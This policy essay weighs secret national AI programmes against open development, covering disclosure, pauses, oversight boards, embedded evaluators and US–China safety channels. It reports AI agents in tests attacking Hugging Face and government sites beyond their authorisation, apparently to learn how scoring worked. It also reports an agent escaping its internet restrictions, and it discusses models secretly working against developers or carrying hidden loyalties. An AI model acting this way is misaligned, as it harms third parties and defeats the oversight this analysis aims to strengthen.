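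The case for closure is strongest for weights and advanced training methods, because a criminal group that could never train a frontier model could run a stolen or downloaded one. But withholding weights also has a safety drawback, since open-weight models allow independent auditing, as Sarah Kreps points out in the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues.

### What a classified programme would have revealed

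From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

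If the agents had belonged to a classified programme, Hugging Face could still have announced the attack, but the programme could have hidden its own part. Hugging Face might then have blamed criminals or a foreign state, and other developers would not have learned that agents in a test could carry out such an attack. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for a deliberate act.

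OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Australian intrusion happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. A classified American programme might have told Australia privately, because the two countries share a great deal of intelligence. It would have had less reason to warn a country outside that partnership, since the warning would have revealed what its AI could do.

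The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and described the incident within days. A classified programme could have kept such an event secret, because there was no victim to complain.

Some information might come out later. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate the project if it were a defence contract. The department must send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that threatens national security. The public might therefore wait about eight months to hear of an incident, compared with six weeks for METR's report on the July attack. The published version might also omit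 what other developers most needed to know.

Private companies are not reliably open either. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Congress could impose that duty without creating a national project, but bills to impose it have stalled.

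### Whether a lead pays for caution

Supporters of closed programmes argue that a dangerous model is safer if thieves cannot reach it, and good security does reduce the risk of theft. They also argue that a country with a secure lead can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. This second claim is harder to test, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes halting external cyber tests and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a pause in all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and in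 their use with tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

Both companies did this without a merger or state secrecy, while competing closely with each other. Their lead over foreign developers may have helped. A two-week stop uses up 7 to 12 per cent of a lead of 4 to 7 months, so most of the lead would remain. Anthropic's safety policy explicitly makes caution depend on a lead. According to Semafor, the version that took effect in February no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

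However, the August pauses came within weeks of Kimi K3's release, which appeared to shrink the American lead. If the companies had been responding mainly to the size of that lead, they would have had reason to speed up. Incidents and worrying test results better explain the pauses, and outside attention to those incidents probably added pressure. The pauses were also public, so each company could see that the other had slowed down. A rival state could not see a pause inside a closed programme, so it would have no reason to slow down in return.

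These pauses were also limited. METR still found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in October as before the acceleration, so a company can stop its riskiest work without slowing down much overall.

A state might be less willing to stop developing AI. Forethought warns that if a government merges its developers to beat China, slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead. In November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow measures that stifle AI, according to Veja. In a closed programme, a president with that view could decide whether to continue.

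In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns of "unbridled competition", partly because of how companies test their models. He found in 2025 that outside testers typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releases for many months. Better testing explains only some of the change, because companies were also releasing models with known faults unfixed, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did.

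A merger would remove this pressure between American companies, but not between the United States and China. Brundage proposes addressing it with common safety standards and compliance checks, which could cover both rivalries.

### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She asks how a government could make such a project less dangerous, drawing on interviews with specialists. Her main proposals are:

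- **Reports.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed capability.
- **Emergency halts.** Any technical employee could stop a training run, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt.
- **Checkpoints.** Before moving to the next stage, the team would have to present evidence that this was safe, and a supermajority of a board would have to agree. The stages include training a model, using it internally and giving it new permissions.
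- **A civilian board.** Congress would give technical experts binding power over these decisions.
- **Two separate oversight teams.** Internal auditors would look for failures in the safety work, while another team estimated the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

How much effective compute can grow between reports affects how soon a developer finds dangers. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models after every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make it three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, and those thresholds trigger tests about every 3, 6 and 8 months. A closed programme that reported only every 8 months could discover a danger after it had used the model for months.

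For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff to be able to dispute decisions anonymously through a representative, with a panel required to resolve the disagreement. Existing law protects contractors who reveal a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a risk that nobody has seen before. She therefore suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

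A single project could apply the same limits to all its work, just as a law could apply them to several companies. Fear of China would remain, and Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that it might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

Her proposals also create difficulties. A spy could use the emergency halt to sabotage training, so she would require senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour. It may also be impossible to prove that a very advanced model is safe before training it. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. A government that had built the project to win a race might change the rules to avoid pausing.

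The board therefore needs to be hard to overrule. In 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy, had a panel of four physicists with no binding power, and many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the panel about using the bomb on Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. If a supermajority means two thirds, four of the five would have to approve a new AI model, so one party could not approve it alone. But she would let a simple majority change the reporting requirements, so three members of the president's party could weaken the requirements that provide the information for the board's other decisions.

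Finding independent experts for the board would also be hard, because the project would employ many of the people who understand the technology. She suggests recruiting from METR, Redwood Research and similar groups. In a closed programme, these people would need clearances and could not tell the public much about what they found.

### What evaluators and the accord had delivered

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, see private information and publish their conclusions, which is a compromise between secrecy and publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A closed programme might never release its models, in which case all the danger would arise during training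 and internal use.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, an outside evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing the redacted material.

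Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators still have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

By December 2026, the arrangement had produced METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. The report corrected Anthropic's own risk report, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

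On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A team of six from Apollo has four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

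The White House accord had so far produced mostly promises rather than evidence, because its deadlines for hiring auditors and holding board reviews had not yet arrived. Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord neither requires companies to report incidents to regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting. The government is also poorly equipped to check the companies' work itself. Its main testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI.

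A state could let cleared evaluators into a closed programme on terms at least as good as METR's. But Anthropic accepted public criticism partly because it had promised outside scrutiny and its customers and competitors were watching. A programme that could classify an evaluator's findings and complaints about redactions would be under much less pressure to correct a misleading risk report.

### What rival states could share

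Rival states have often cooperated on the safety of dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research meet similar conditions. The four risks they identify are that joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one side more than the other, expose secrets, or let one side do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Given these risks, two of the most suitable areas are common protocols and methods for verifying compliance with agreements. Research into a model's skill with biological or nuclear weapons is riskier to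 share because it may reveal sensitive national security information.

Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. A programme that banned contact with Chinese scientists would stop its staff from collaborating with them. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes putting verification research outside the secret project, in a national laboratory with looser clearance rules, so that researchers there could work with other countries.

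Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on three things: keeping humans in charge of AI, securing the most capable projects against theft, and limiting what AI reveals about weapons of mass destruction. The two countries spy on each other, but neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal a frontier model, just as each would usually prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.

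To check compliance, Brundage suggests accounting for how each country uses its advanced chips, so that little "dark compute" remains. The accounting would have to be very thorough, because even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of 6 million H100-equivalents, the other 300,000 could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. This figure, scaled down from Berg and Ho's estimate, is more than 100 times the size of the largest known Chinese training run.

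### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Washington's official text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing's calls them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents ended their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement.

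Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The details were still unsettled when Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja.

That meeting produced a broad statement of principle. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes China's official account, in which Xi speaks more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither version provides a way to check compliance. In 2024 the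 two countries had agreed more narrowly to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

A working channel could prevent an accident like the July attack from looking like an act of war. But the governments must first learn of the accident, and Lee and Hedlin argue that AI companies in both countries do not currently give them the necessary information. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, with no central body for AI safety. A closed national programme would solve part of this problem, because the government would own the information. The government would also have a stronger motive to keep an incident secret, since by admitting it they would reveal to China how capable the programme's agents were.

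### Power in one project

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson object to merging AI laboratories into a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any separate laboratory and no domestic competitor to limit it. It would also have less commercial reason to sell its best models, so people outside the project would have weaker AI with which to resist it. Since there is only one president, one project could work more closely with the White House than several companies could, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

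Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. Someone inside the project could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly served one person or group. Rival laboratories have the skill to find such a fault and a commercial reason to expose it. If they were merged into the project, most of the people with that skill would work for it, and classification rules could prevent those who left from speaking. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country.

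Power may also concentrate without a merger, as OpenAI and Anthropic acquire a growing share of the world's chips. A national project would at least answer to elected leaders instead of company executives, but elections are a weak check on a project voters know little about.

Forethought suggests several ways to limit a single project. The government could license the project's models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. It could also require the project to publish information about its capabilities and risks, restrict its right to earn money, and ban it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Licensing and publication would make the programme much less closed, though licensing would still leave one organisation in charge of the underlying model.

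Hadshar and Davidson doubt that any of these checks would be strong enough. Competing companies sell good products because they would otherwise fail, whereas a single project would share access only as long as government policy required it. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would not solve this problem, because she limits it to technical safety and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside her study. Courts and Congress could enforce limits, but they would depend on the project for information about what its AI could do.
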